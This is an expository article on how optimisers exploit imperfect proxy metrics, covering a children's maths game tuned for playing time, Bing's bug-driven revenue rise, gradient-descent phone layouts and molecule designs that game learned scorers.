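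The players came from GameUp, part of the educational site BrainPOP, which is popular with teachers of children aged roughly 9 to 14. Nearly all play took place during school hours. The children could stop whenever they wanted, but for many the alternative may have been another exercise. Some long sessions might therefore show only that the game was more fun than schoolwork.

### Easier versions kept children playing

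Many game designers and psychologists believed that people enjoy a moderate challenge most and lose interest if a game is too easy or too hard. Enjoyment plotted against difficulty would then form an upside-down U. A study of online chess had supported this idea: players reported the most enjoyment when they had about a 20% chance of winning.

If the same were true of the maths game, maximising playing time would have been fairly safe. People would have played moderately difficult versions longest, so optimisation would not have favoured trivially easy ones.

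Lomas and colleagues first tested this in 10,478 sessions by varying how far off an estimate could be and still hit the target. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, any estimate between 15 and 25 hits a target at 20 on a line from 0 to 100. The last column of this table is a rough calculation from their averages.

| Tolerance | Estimates per session | Seconds of play | Estimates that hit | Misses per session |
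|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.6 | 60.9 | 29% | about 9 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 66.5 | 43% | about 8 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 71.6 | 63% | about 6 |

Children who got the largest targets made about a third more estimates than those who got the smallest, and played 18% longer. There was no sign of an ideal difficulty in the middle. But children still missed a lot in even the easiest version, so perhaps it wasn't easy enough to bore them.

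The researchers then ran a much larger experiment over about six weeks in the spring of 2012, with 69,642 sessions. They combined two types of target, nine target sizes, eight time limits and four ways of ordering the questions, which makes 576 designs, or 14,400 when each is paired with 25 sets of numbers to estimate. (The paper gives 28,800 because it counts each design twice, once for stronger and once for weaker players.) There were fewer than five sessions per design on average, far too few to find the single best one, so the researchers instead estimated the effect of each feature, and of pairs of features, across all the sessions.

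People played longer as the targets got larger, all the way up to the largest, which covered 40% of the line and which the researchers had thought "simply too easy" when they made it. People also played longer with longer time limits, and the shortest limits, which began at two seconds, put players off more than any other feature. When the researchers combined all the features into a predicted chance of success, they again found that the easier the game was, the longer people played. They acknowledged that boredom might still appear if players hit the target more than 90% of the time, a range where they had little data.

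Playing time depended on more than difficulty. Among stronger players doing fractions, a varied set of 45 fractions kept people playing longer than an easier set of 15. Repeating a question immediately after a wrong answer raised the success rate but had little effect on playing time. Lomas later proposed the maxim "Not too hard, not too boring". More variety, which might well be good for learning, and enormous targets both got people to play longer, and a count of minutes or estimates doesn't distinguish between them.

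The result could depend on whether the researchers measured playing time or the number of estimates. Players who clicked to find submarines made more estimates than those who typed numbers for ships (17.0 against 12.2) but played for less time (60 seconds against 73), because typing an answer takes longer than clicking. The researchers therefore multiplied the two measures and took the logarithm, and neither type of target came out ahead on this combined measure.

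### Did the children learn less?

Lomas and colleagues also tested whether the easy versions taught as well as the hard ones. They measured how quickly errors shrank over the first 30 estimates for 1,392 players who had made more than 30 estimates with decimals. Players with large targets improved more slowly than those with small ones. If target size had no effect on learning, a difference this big would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

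The game's feedback probably explains part of this. The game shows a correction only after a miss, and children with the largest targets in the smaller experiment missed less often. They played longer but saw about six corrections per session, by the rough calculation in the table, compared with about nine for children with the smallest targets. A player who narrowly misses a small target also learns that the estimate needs to be better, while the same click on a huge target earns a gold star.

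The evidence is fairly weak, and the researchers themselves called it preliminary. According to the abstract, "the most engaging design conditions produced the slowest rates of learning", but the researchers compared only target sizes. They also excluded everyone who gave up before the thirty-first estimate, probably most players. The children who persist with a tiny target may be more determined than those who persist with a huge one. The proportion of weaker players hardly differed between target sizes, but the researchers could judge ability only from a four-question test, which wouldn't show how determined a player was.

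A slower rate of learning can also be worth accepting if people practise for longer. The researchers measured improvement against the logarithm of the number of estimates, so each doubling of practice counts the same. On that scale, an increase from 12.6 estimates to 17.0 adds only about 12%, which would make up for learning that was up to about a tenth slower. For target size, playing time and learning had therefore probably already begun to diverge, though nobody measured how much each child had learned by the end of a session.

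Near the end of the paper, the researchers themselves asked whether maximising voluntary playing time was an appropriate goal when using data to design a game, and suggested looking for ways to optimise learning and engagement together.

### The enormous submarine

In the 2013 experiments, each design's share of players did not depend on how well it performed. In *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem*, Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues (2016) instead used bandit algorithms to choose which designs to show. They wanted to show interface designers that these algorithms could quickly explore many options and pick the best without anyone analysing the results.

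The researchers' first experiment divided 10,832 players at random among three algorithms. One of the three was presumably random assignment, since the researchers describe the study as a comparison of bandits with random assignment. Each algorithm could choose from the same six designs, a ship or a submarine in one of three sizes. The score was the total number of estimates players made.

The bandits worked as intended, and their players made more estimates in total. The conference slides *Continuous improvement* (Lomas, Patel and Forlizzi, 2018) label the best design "Ship 90" and the worst "Ship 97". The numbers appear to be the percentage accuracy a player needed for a hit. If so, the best design was the easiest ship and the worst was the hardest, as the 2013 results would suggest. All six designs were reasonable versions of the game, so favouring the easiest one did no obvious harm.

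For the follow-up experiment, with 5,849 players, the researchers added some designs they considered "ridiculously bad", including one with an enormous submarine. Some of these scored best, so the bandits sent more and more players to them, until most players were getting a bad design. People began phoning the researchers to report bugs. In their 2021 paper on data-informed systems, Lomas and colleagues recall having to explain that there was no bug and that they were "just optimizing regarding whatever students were playing the most".

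The researchers drew the giant submarine and put it on the list themselves, and the bandit only decided how often to show it, though their remark that the system "spun out of control" could suggest that the algorithm invented the design. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often an optimiser will find such a design by itself. It does show that the proxy couldn't be relied on to reject a plainly bad design, even when the people who made the design expected it to lose. A rule limiting the size of the target would have kept the submarine out. A program free to adjust the submarine's size would probably have enlarged it too, since playing time in the 2013 data rose with target size up to the largest target.

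Nobody seems to have measured how much children learned from the version with the enormous submarine. The researchers suggest that people may have played it for so long because it was very easy. When the hidden submarine covers most of the line, a child can hit it by clicking almost anywhere and has little reason to think about where the number belongs. The novelty of a giant submarine, which is quite funny at first, could also have kept people playing.

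The result complicates an ethical argument for using bandits in schools. Lomas and colleagues point out that a bandit gives fewer students the low-performing versions than an ordinary experiment would. The argument works only if the versions that score well on the proxy are also good for students. In this case the bandit gave the bad designs to most of the players, whereas an ordinary experiment would have given each bad design to a fixed share of them.

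### What the researchers concluded

The 2016 paper's main advice is that human participation is essential to ensure that an AI system optimises the right metric. Duan and colleagues repeated this warning in 2020 when they optimised phone layouts. In 2021, Lomas and colleagues wrote more specifically that the algorithm had worked but the measure of success was at fault. They had wanted children to learn, but found learning hard to measure, so they accepted engagement as an early sign of it.

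They suggest that they could have optimised for the accuracy of students' answers as well as the number. This probably wouldn't have helped. In the smaller 2013 experiment, average accuracy was 79% with the smallest targets and 80% with the largest, so rewarding accuracy would hardly have penalised big targets. If accuracy meant the proportion of hits, the enormous submarine would have scored even better. Measuring how much each child improves would be more useful, but it requires many estimates from the same child, and a bandit has to update its choices using results that arrive within minutes.

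The researchers say that choosing better metrics isn't enough, and that people need to respond regularly and quickly to the effects of the chosen metrics. They already had a screen that showed each design's score. In hindsight, they thought it should also have included a screenshot of each version or a link to it, so that somebody could compare the scores with the experience of playing.

They explain the general idea with a thermostat. An ordinary thermostat turns on the heating when the room falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A better one would also check whether 68 is the right temperature, given the season and whether anyone is at home. Organisation theorists call the first single-loop learning and the second double-loop learning. In the maths game, the bandit was the single loop, and the second loop would have been a person who asked from time to time whether playing time still measured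 what it was supposed to measure.

The people who phoned had noticed the giant submarine without any data, and a screenshot would have been enough to reveal it, but probably not the subtler problem of 2013, when a larger but ordinary-looking target seemed to slow children's learning. The researchers found this effect only by following more than a thousand players through 30 estimates each. Other researchers have since begun to test how well human reviewers catch such faults.

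### Optimising a game for fun

Playing time is a much better proxy when the goal is enjoyment. In *Designing Engaging Games Using Bayesian Optimization*, Mohammad Khajah and colleagues (2016) looked for the most engaging settings of two simple games in which the player steers past obstacles or jumps between platforms. They paid people to try a game for a few minutes, then let them stop or carry on unpaid.

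The optimiser could vary three settings continuously, so it couldn't try every option as a bandit can. Bayesian optimisation instead fits a smooth statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts how well untried settings will do and how uncertain each prediction is, and the program uses both to choose what to test next. For example, if moderate gaps between obstacles have done well and wide gaps badly, it can skip most of the wide gaps and test settings that might do better.

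Two of the settings visibly changed the difficulty, for example through the spacing of obstacles. The third secretly helped players by slightly correcting their path. Changing the visible difficulty affected engagement only when combined with the secret help. Khajah and colleagues took this as a sign that people keep playing when they feel competent. This fits a prediction in the 2013 paper on the maths game that success would motivate players more if they could credit it to themselves rather than to an easy game.

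The researchers also asked players how long they thought other people would play, and surveyed them about the experience. The measures agreed, which makes it less likely that people kept playing for some reason unrelated to enjoyment. Secretly helping players may be a good design for a game whose only purpose is fun, but in a maths game it could lead children to believe they were good at fractions when the program had moved their answers closer to the target.

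### The Bing bug that raised revenue

Large companies have had the same problem with metrics that seemed obviously connected to success. The two main long-term goals of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, were to increase its share of all searches and its revenue per search. During one experiment, a bug gave users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

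People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and the adverts looked more relevant next to bad results, so people clicked on them more. If Bing had judged experiments by these two numbers, it would have had a reason to make its results worse on purpose. Kohavi and colleagues had already warned against choosing a criterion for which it is "easy to beat the control by doing something clearly 'wrong'", and the giant submarine fits that description well.

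Bing's team then worked out which part of the query count they actually wanted to increase. The number of distinct queries in a month is

users × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters decide how many users see each version, so the first term can't help to choose between versions. The last term is ambiguous. More queries per session can mean that people are struggling to find an answer, but fewer can mean that they have given up. The middle term rises when people come back more often, which satisfied users should do. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's overall evaluation criterion.

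For example, somebody who visits Bing 10 times a month and makes 2 queries per visit makes 20 queries in total. If a bug worsens the results and pushes this up to 2.2 queries per visit, the total rises to 22, which looks like a 10% improvement. If the same person later becomes frustrated and visits only 8 times a month, the total falls to 17.6. A short experiment might record only the rise, but sessions per user would at least fall, as it should, once people started to leave.

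Sessions per user is still a proxy, because someone who got a bad answer could in principle return an hour later with the same question, which would count as a new session. Slower signs of satisfaction are also harder to measure. For several of Bing's key metrics, Kohavi and colleagues found that running an experiment longer didn't reduce the uncertainty about the effect in the usual way. A team under pressure to show results may well prefer a number that moves within days, even if it is a worse guide to what users want. At Amazon, pop-up adverts won their A/B tests because they brought in more money at first, and stayed on the site for months before the company could show that they were reducing customers' goodwill and revenue in the long run.

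A surprisingly high score can also be real. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later book by Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu that shares its title with the 2012 paper, describes a test of a new layout for the titles of Bing's adverts. Within hours, the new version was making so much money that it triggered an automatic alert. Such alerts usually point to a serious bug, such as a system that records every sale twice or a page on which only the adverts appear, but this time there was no bug. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the effect held up when the team repeated the experiment. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, stresses that revenue alone could not show that the new layout was better, since covering the site with adverts would raise revenue too. Bing also checked measures of user experience, including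 sessions per user, and none had got significantly worse.

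## Phone layouts optimised for predicted task time and errors, 2020

Bing could test two versions of a page on real users, but a designer still placing the buttons in a new app has no users yet. In *Optimizing User Interface Layouts via Gradient Descent*, Duan, Wierzynski and Nachman (2020) trained a neural network to predict how quickly and accurately people would work with a phone layout, then used a program to adjust layouts to improve the predicted speed and accuracy. People did work faster with the resulting layouts, but in most cases the researchers had first repaired them by hand because the program had left some buttons tiny and misaligned.

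### A photo editor in 108 layouts

The network learned from a single app, a photo editor for adding stickers and filters. The researchers made 108 versions of it, which differed in the position, size and orientation of elements such as the stickers, the slider and the Save and Cancel buttons. They designed five versions to follow published guidelines and three to violate them. A program generated 50 more at random, and another 50 by taking the designs that followed the guidelines, resizing their elements by up to 30% and sometimes swapping neighbouring ones.

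The researchers recruited 379 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each one a single layout. Everyone edited 20 photos by following the same 284 short instructions, such as adding a certain sticker or dragging it to a coloured rectangle. This produced more than 107,000 timed tasks, but an average of only three and a half people used each layout, so one slow person could make a layout look slow.

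For each task and layout, the score to minimise was

average time × (1 + 0.5 × fraction of people who made an error)

where the average covers only successful attempts. Suppose three people try a task, the successful ones take 2 seconds on average, and one person makes a mistake. The score is then 2 × (1 + 0.5/3), or about 2.33. For the most serious mistake, tapping Save or Cancel by accident, the factor was 0.8 instead of 0.5, which would give 2.53.

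The researchers tuned these factors to emphasise errors as much as they could without making the score too hard for the network to predict. The factors don't estimate how much a mistake affects the user. A user who tapped Save or Cancel by accident had to redo every task for that photo. With about 14 tasks per photo at roughly 2 seconds each, a mistake near the end wasted almost half a minute. Even if every user made that mistake, the score for a 2-second task would rise by only 1.6 seconds.

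### Good layouts barely beat random ones

As a sanity check, the researchers compared the average total score of each kind of layout. The standard error in the last column measures how uncertain each average is.

| Kind of layout | Number | Average total score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to be good | 5 | 564.0 | 10.7 |
| Good designs, randomly altered | 50 | 580.7 | 9.1 |
| Random | 50 | 588.2 | 9.7 |
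| Designed to be bad | 3 | 638.8 | 46.7 |

The groups rank in the order you'd hope for, but the good layouts beat the random ones by only 24 points, or about 4%. That difference has an uncertainty of about 14 points, so it could be luck. The average for the bad layouts is even more uncertain because there were only three.

People can get used to almost any layout over 284 tasks. A Save button in a strange place is slow to find on the first photo but much quicker to find by the twentieth. Design guidelines also serve purposes other than speed, such as making an app pleasant to look at. Whatever the reason, an optimiser that improves this score by 5% has gained more than a designer gains by following the guidelines instead of scattering the elements at random, so its layout can have an excellent score and still look scattered.

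The network had an R² of 0.79, meaning that it explained 79% of the variation in times for different elements at different stages of practice. This doesn't show how well it could tell a fast layout from a slow one, which is what an optimiser needs. Dragging a sticker takes longer than tapping a button, and people speed up with practice, whatever the layout. A network could learn both facts and still be poor at comparing layouts. The paper gives no R² for whole layouts.

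### Gradient descent on a layout

Programmers normally use gradient descent to train a neural network. They calculate how a small change in each of the network's internal weights would affect its error, change all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. Duan and colleagues kept the trained weights fixed and applied the same procedure to the network's input, the layout:

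new layout = old layout − step size × slope of the objective

The slope measures how the predicted total would change if an element moved slightly or became a little wider or taller. If moving the Save button to the right would lower the total, the program moves it a small step to the right. A button has to stay in one place for all the tasks, so the program averages the slopes over the whole task sequence. It took 500 steps from each starting layout and kept the version with the lowest predicted total.

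The network also takes the user's age and handedness as inputs. To represent the whole population, the researchers entered an age of 37.7, the average for adult iPhone users, and a left-handedness value of 0.1.

A low predicted time doesn't prevent two buttons from sliding on top of each other or off the edge of the screen, so the researchers added penalties to the objective. Each penalty is zero while the layout obeys a rule and grows steadily as the layout breaks it. A minimum button width of 10% of the screen, for instance, could take the form

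constant × max(0, 0.10 − width)

With a constant of 10,000, a button 9% as wide as the screen adds 100 points to a total that is otherwise around 560. No plausible gain in speed would offset that, so the program widens the button again. Duan and colleagues used 10,000 for elements that overlap or leave the screen, and smaller constants for less serious matters, such as keeping related elements together. The optimiser can break a rule with a small constant if the predicted gain is large enough.

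The overlap penalty can keep stickers below a row of buttons if they start there, because it pushes them back down whenever they move up into the row. The researchers therefore let two overlapping elements swap places if the slopes suggested that this would help.

### Looser rules and smaller buttons

At first the researchers imposed strict rules, including large minimum sizes and a penalty for separating the stickers from the buttons that control which stickers appear. With these rules, the program improved one photo editor layout by a predicted 6.3%, and the result needed no repair. The researchers attribute the improvement to larger stickers and other elements, which are easier to hit.

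A second photo editor layout was already good, and the strict rules left little room to improve it. The researchers removed most of them and kept only low minimum sizes. The predicted gain rose to 7.1%, but Save and Cancel were now too small and some elements no longer lined up. After the researchers resized and aligned the elements by hand, the predicted gain was 4.7%.

The researchers then tried a recipe planner, which the network had never seen. Its users drag ingredients they like or dislike into two boxes and tap a button to get recipes. Under strict rules, the program found no improvement. With looser rules, it found predicted gains of 5.8% for a bad starting layout and 4.1% for a good one. The researchers again had to enlarge and align some elements, which reduced the first predicted gain to 3.2% but raised the second to 5.4%.

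On this last layout, the researchers' tidying improved the optimiser's score, which would be odd if a better score required an uglier layout. Gradient descent makes small changes from its starting point, so it can settle on a layout that only a larger change would improve. If anything, the raw version of this layout had been optimised too little.

Loosening the rules enlarged the design space to include layouts that the network rated highly but the researchers didn't want. The amount of optimisation stayed the same, at 500 steps.

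### What the tests on people measured

The researchers then had Mechanical Turk workers use the original and optimised layouts, with at least ten people for each version of the photo editor.

| Starting layout | Predicted gain, raw output | Predicted gain after repair | Version tested | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo editor 1 | 6.3% | no repair | raw | 8.9% |
| Photo editor 2 | 7.1% | 4.7% | repaired | 2.0% |
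| Recipe planner 1 | 5.8% | 3.2% | repaired, apparently | 9.2% |
| Recipe planner 2 | 4.1% | 5.4% | repaired, apparently | 4.9% |

The paper doesn't state which version of the recipe planner the workers used. But it reports the observed gains next to the predictions for the repaired layouts, so the workers almost certainly used those. The only raw output that people definitely used came from the strict rules, and it did better than predicted.

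The paper shows real gains from optimisation combined, in three cases out of four, with repair by hand. It can't show how much the program contributed in those three, because nobody asked a designer to spend the same time improving the original layout without it. The researchers judged the other raw outputs to be bad by looking at them. They were probably right that tiny Save and Cancel buttons are a bad idea, but nobody measured whether people would be faster or slower with the raw layouts than with the repaired ones.

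All four observed gains were in the predicted direction, which is encouraging, especially for an app outside the training data. But the sizes didn't match the predictions. The layout with the smallest predicted gain had the largest observed one, perhaps because it started out bad and had the most room to improve.

The paper's significance tests are hard to reconcile with its other data. For the 8.9% gain, it reports a t-statistic (the gain divided by its uncertainty) of 16.7, which implies an uncertainty of about half a percentage point. For the uncertainty to be that small with about a dozen people per version, their totals would have to differ by only 1 or 2%. The earlier scores for the good layouts suggest that people differ by about 8%. If that was also true in the final test, each gain is uncertain by about three percentage points. The two gains of around 9% would still be fairly convincing,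 but the 2.0% gain could easily be zero.

Duan and colleagues cite maths-game experiments by Lomas and colleagues for the warning that output may be unsatisfactory when metrics are "optimized to the extreme", and they saw their own results as support for it. They acknowledge that their layouts didn't look much better than before, and suggest adding a measure of appearance to the objective, such as an existing formula for symmetry. They also propose that designers and the optimiser take turns. A designer would draw a first layout and specify the rules, the optimiser would improve the layout, and the designer would tidy the result, check its predicted score and run the optimiser again. The optimiser saves the layout at every step, so the designer could also choose an earlier version that scores slightly worse but looks better.

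The citation fits the lack of a measure of appearance better than it fits the idea of an extreme. In the maths-game study, real players spent longer on a plainly bad design. The bad designs' advantage in the phone experiment was modest and only predicted.

### Do smaller buttons prevent errors?

Duan and colleagues guessed that the program had made some elements very small in order to reduce errors. This seems backwards, since small buttons are harder to hit. Yamanaka, Usuba and colleagues (2024), in *Tappy Plugin for Figma*, use a formula that puts numbers on this for phones. It treats taps as scattered around the centre of a button in a bell curve. For a button W millimetres wide and H millimetres high,

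chance of a hit = erf(W / 2√2σₓ) × erf(H / 2√2σᵧ)

where σₓ = √(0.0149W² + 0.9414) and σᵧ = √(0.0091H² + 1.0949) measure the horizontal and vertical scatter. The function erf gives the share of a bell curve that falls within a certain distance of its centre. People aim more carefully at smaller buttons, but the constants mean that the scatter never falls much below a millimetre in either direction. The formula gives the following results for square buttons.

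| Size of button | Predicted hits |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 mm | 71% |
| 5 × 5 mm | 94% |
| 7 × 7 mm | 99% |
| 9 × 9 mm | 99.7% |

The Android guidelines recommend touch targets of at least 9 mm. By the same formula, people would hit a button 1.9 mm wide and 10 mm high only about two times in three. Minimising average time under Fitts' law produced a Cancel button of that size.

An optimiser with an explicit model of pointing errors also produces larger targets. When Wang and colleagues set their layout program to minimise the predicted error in hitting a menu, it enlarged the menu for people with unsteady hands, even though this spoiled the grid's alignment.

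However, these calculations cover only people who are trying to hit the element. If people keep hitting an element by accident, making it smaller can prevent errors. *Tappy* (2024) describes an information icon that overlaps a link on a Japanese search page and has a predicted hit rate of about 82%. Making the icon 3 mm larger would raise this to at least 95%, but putting more space between the icon and the links would also reduce accidental taps.

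This might explain the tiny Save and Cancel buttons. People needed one of them about once per photo but could hit either by accident during any other task, and the score penalised that mistake most heavily. Shrinking the buttons could lower the total score, even though it made saving a photo more awkward. This would be much the same trade as the one made by the optimiser that shrank Cancel to speed up Save.

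There isn't enough evidence to tell whether this happened. The network predicts time and errors as one combined number, so its output doesn't show which of the two was predicted to fall. Its predictions weren't consistently better for small elements, since the repairs worsened two of the predictions and improved the third. The researchers explained one of the worse predictions by saying that misaligned elements stand out and are easier to find. The network's predictions for unusually small buttons may also have been wrong. Somebody could test the guess by timing people on two layouts that differ only in the size of Save and Cancel.

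### Staying close to the original

The nearest successor to this work is *Reflow* (Wu, Barik and colleagues, 2022), a system from Carnegie Mellon and Apple. It also uses gradient descent and a neural network, but to make small changes to existing apps for a particular person. The user first taps targets all over the screen, and the program estimates which areas that person finds hard to reach. It then moves and enlarges elements to increase the predicted chance that the user will hit them.

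To guard against strange results, Wu and colleagues penalised layouts whose proportions differed from the original, kept every element within a range of sizes, and stopped the optimiser when it produced overlaps it couldn't resolve. In a test with ten people, navigation was 9% faster on average. But participants noticed that some elements had moved past their neighbours and that controls in navigation bars no longer lined up.

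In response, the researchers had the program detect the alignment and order of elements in the original and try to preserve both. Six experts then judged the revised system from video. Five expected faster selection, but four thought the alignment had got worse, and four thought the screens were more cluttered. One expert disagreed on both points and found the screens much less cluttered. Wu and colleagues still describe the disruption as minimal, which is fair if they mean that the apps remained recognisable. The speed test used an uncorrected version, so nobody measured whether the corrected layouts were still 9% faster.

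### When the simulated user is noisy

Reaching for buttons in virtual reality tires the arm. *Designing Fatigue-Aware VR Interfaces via Biomechanical Models* (2026) describes layouts optimised for a simulated user, a computer model of a right arm with 32 muscles, trained to press buttons in mid-air. The optimiser had to place three buttons on a grid of 18 cells and could not change their size.

The researchers compared layouts from two optimisers with a plain row of buttons in the middle. Bayesian optimisation tried 265 layouts and recommended one based on noisy scores. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from repeated trials which choices tend to score well, chose the bottom right of the grid. Eighteen right-handed people then used all three layouts and rated their exertion on a ten-point scale.

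| Layout | Simulated effort when chosen | Simulated effort over 30 new trials | Exertion reported by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain row in the middle | not optimised | 30.5 | 3.6 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 25.3 | 33.0 | 5.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | not reported | 22.9 | 1.9 |

The simulator ranked the three layouts in the same order as people did. Reinforcement learning found a layout that was clearly less tiring than the plain row and no slower to use. The Bayesian layout was worse than the plain row. It had scored well when the optimiser chose it, but it probably owed much of that score to luck, as when one of many equally fast layouts happens to be measured as the fastest. Running the simulation again was enough to reveal the problem, and would have taken far less effort than a study with 18 people.

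The simulated user was a useful guide, at least for right-handed people and for the one quantity it was built to predict. Wang and colleagues had similar success with a simulation of visual search, which predicts how long people take to find something on a screen. When they removed their rule that related elements should be close together and minimised predicted search time instead, the program still grouped related elements. The simulation predicted searches of 2.5 seconds on this layout, compared with 3.0 seconds on one optimised without the simulation, but the researchers didn't time people on either. These results suggest that a richer model of the user can sometimes replace a rule that a designer would otherwise have to remember.

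Another approach is to rely less on the model once real users are available. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) notes that most earlier systems optimised for an average user or a fixed group and didn't learn from the people who later used the design. It uses simulated users to train an optimiser, which then adapts the interface to each real person in as few trials as possible. An error in the simulation should do less harm, because the optimiser can correct for it using the person's own performance.

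### AI agents as the users

The user can also be an AI agent that operates websites by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) had language models write 52 small web apps, let agents attempt tasks in them, and had the models revise the apps in response. They deliberately measured success by whether the agents completed the tasks, not by appearance.

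The revised apps had plainer styling, stronger contrast and simpler layouts. One gained "increase" and "reduce" buttons beside its sliders, because sliders are awkward for an agent. Many people would welcome such changes too, but Lin and colleagues didn't test that, and some apps were meant to look decorative. One request was for a farm scheme's page in a hand-drawn watercolour style. The revisions helped the weaker models' apps most. For apps written by GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, the agents' success rate rose only from 24.5% to 26.0%, and it sometimes fell when revisions continued for several rounds.

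### Adding a score for appearance

*Optimizing Perceived Aesthetics of UIs Using Metric Guided Generative Pipelines* (Wörmann, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Leipzig University, used gradient descent to try to improve the appearance of phone layouts, which is close to Duan and colleagues' main suggestion. A neural network learned from about 2,000 screenshots, which people had rated from 1 to 5, to predict how attractive people would find a screen. The program cut real app screens into their elements and moved them around to increase the predicted rating.

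The predicted ratings went up, but Wörmann inspected 20 randomly chosen examples and found no significant visible difference in any of them. In one case, the predicted improvement was equivalent to every rater giving the screen one extra point out of five. Wörmann concluded that the optimiser had found weaknesses in the network, whose score could rise after shifts too small to matter to a person. Starting from random positions instead of the original layout gave similar results.

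The thesis doesn't rule out the version Duan and colleagues had suggested, because theirs would use a fixed formula for appearance alongside predicted speed. The faults also differed, since their program made changes that anyone could see and somebody could fix by hand, while a designer would have found nothing to repair in Wörmann's screens and no improvement to keep.

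## Designs optimised against learned scorers, 2018–2026

Wörmann's optimised screens had higher predicted ratings but looked the same as before. Researchers who use learned scorers to design molecules, proteins and images have had similar trouble, often with stranger results. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this "objective hacking", where the search exploits the scorer's mistakes about designs unlike its training data.

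### Why a search finds the scorer's mistakes

Researchers build a learned scorer by collecting designs that have already been measured, then adjusting a neural network until its predictions are close to those measurements on average. The network also outputs a score for designs unlike any in the collection, but the training did nothing to keep that score close to the true value.

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, give an example in which the design is a single number. They represented true quality as a curve with two bumps and trained a small network on noisy measurements from only half of the range. Its predictions kept rising beyond the data, where the true curve falls rapidly to zero. An optimiser maximising those predictions would have chosen a worthless design at the end of the range. Another network, trained on data from the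 whole range, had no error this serious.

Real designs can have dozens or thousands of adjustable features, so most possible designs are far from any measured one. The network overrates some of these distant designs and underrates others. An optimiser looks for the highest score, so it passes over the underrated designs and returns an overrated one, even though the errors might cancel out in an average. Similarly, the layout that comes first among 20 equally fast ones is there by luck. Timing that layout again would expose the luck, but the network gives a design the same wrong score every time.

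Image classifiers have a related weakness. A program can slightly change the pixels of a correctly labelled photo, in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error, until the classifier labels it wrongly. A person may see no difference. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. The calculation is much the same as gradient descent on a phone layout. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that optimising a design against a learned scorer naturally leads to such inputs, although nobody is trying to fool the scorer.

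They call the resemblance superficial. A practical difference is that anyone can see that an altered photo of a cat still shows a cat, but somebody has to make an altered protein to find out whether it is really better. Making the network's output change smoothly, a common defence for classifiers, may fail for designs because their true quality can change abruptly. Kim and colleagues mention that replacing a single amino acid can transform a protein's properties.

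Improving a scorer's average accuracy doesn't guarantee a good design. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proofs of this by Balkanski and Singer. One concerns a family of bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. A program can learn to predict these functions well from a moderate number of examples, and anyone who knows the function can easily find the bottom of the bowl. Yet no program can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum from a manageable number of examples. The examples are enough to predict the function's value almost everywhere, but they don't contain the details that determine where the bottom is. Balkanski and Singer built these functions to be difficult, so the proof doesn't mean that real design problems are hopeless.

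### Long chains and surplus rings

Some of the clearest examples come from penalised logP, a score on which chemistry programs have competed for years. LogP describes how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. It is the logarithm of the ratio between its concentrations in octanol, an oily alcohol, and in water, so a value of 3 means a thousand times as much in the octanol. Drug designers usually want a moderate value, because a drug has to travel in the blood and also cross fatty membranes. *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration* (2020) gives the score as

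logP − synthetic accessibility penalty − ring penalty

where the first penalty is higher for molecules that are hard to make, and the other applies to rings of more than six atoms.

The usual software estimates logP by adding up a contribution for each atom. Chemists fitted those contributions to measured compounds, so even this formula is partly learned. The sum is sensible for molecules of ordinary size. But every extra carbon in a chain adds a little more, and a plain chain has no rings and looks easy to make, so the score can keep rising even when the chain is long enough to be a wax. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) describes the score as easy to maximise if nothing requires the molecules to be realistic.

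Penalties don't necessarily stop an optimiser from exploiting its scorer. In *Grammars and reinforcement learning for molecule optimization* (2018), the optimiser added as many aromatic rings (flat, stable rings such as benzene) as it could. This raised logP but made the molecule look very hard to synthesise. The optimiser then attached many halogen atoms, which improved the synthesis score again. The final score was about ten times the previous best, but the molecules were not realistic candidates for anything useful. Further penalties for aromatic rings and for straying from known molecules reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

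The program in the 2020 paper produced long chains of sulphur instead. Other researchers had seen similar chains from reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm and a third kind of search, which suggests that the score caused the problem rather than any one optimiser.

A comparison in *Molecule Design by Latent Prompt Transformer* (2024) shows how misleading a ranking by this score can be. The last column gives each program's best drug-likeness score (from 0 to 1) when it optimised for that score instead.

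| Program | Limit on molecule length | Best penalised logP | Best drug-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| JT-VAE | no | 5.30 | 0.925 |
| GCPN | yes | 7.98 | 0.948 |
| MolDQN | yes | 11.8 | 0.948 |
| MARS | no | 45.0 | 0.948 |

MARS scores more than eight times as high as JT-VAE on penalised logP, but the two programs are almost level on drug-likeness, which also takes a molecule's size into account. The paper notes that penalised logP rises with a molecule's length, so it limited the length of its own molecules.

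A size limit changes which designs score best but not what the score rewards. *TRACE* (2026), which uses penalised logP only as a diagnostic, allowed at most 60 non-hydrogen atoms per molecule. The best molecules from the two leading programs averaged 59.2 and 59.8 atoms. One program's best molecules contained long water-repelling chains and, in some runs, odd clusters of phosphorus.

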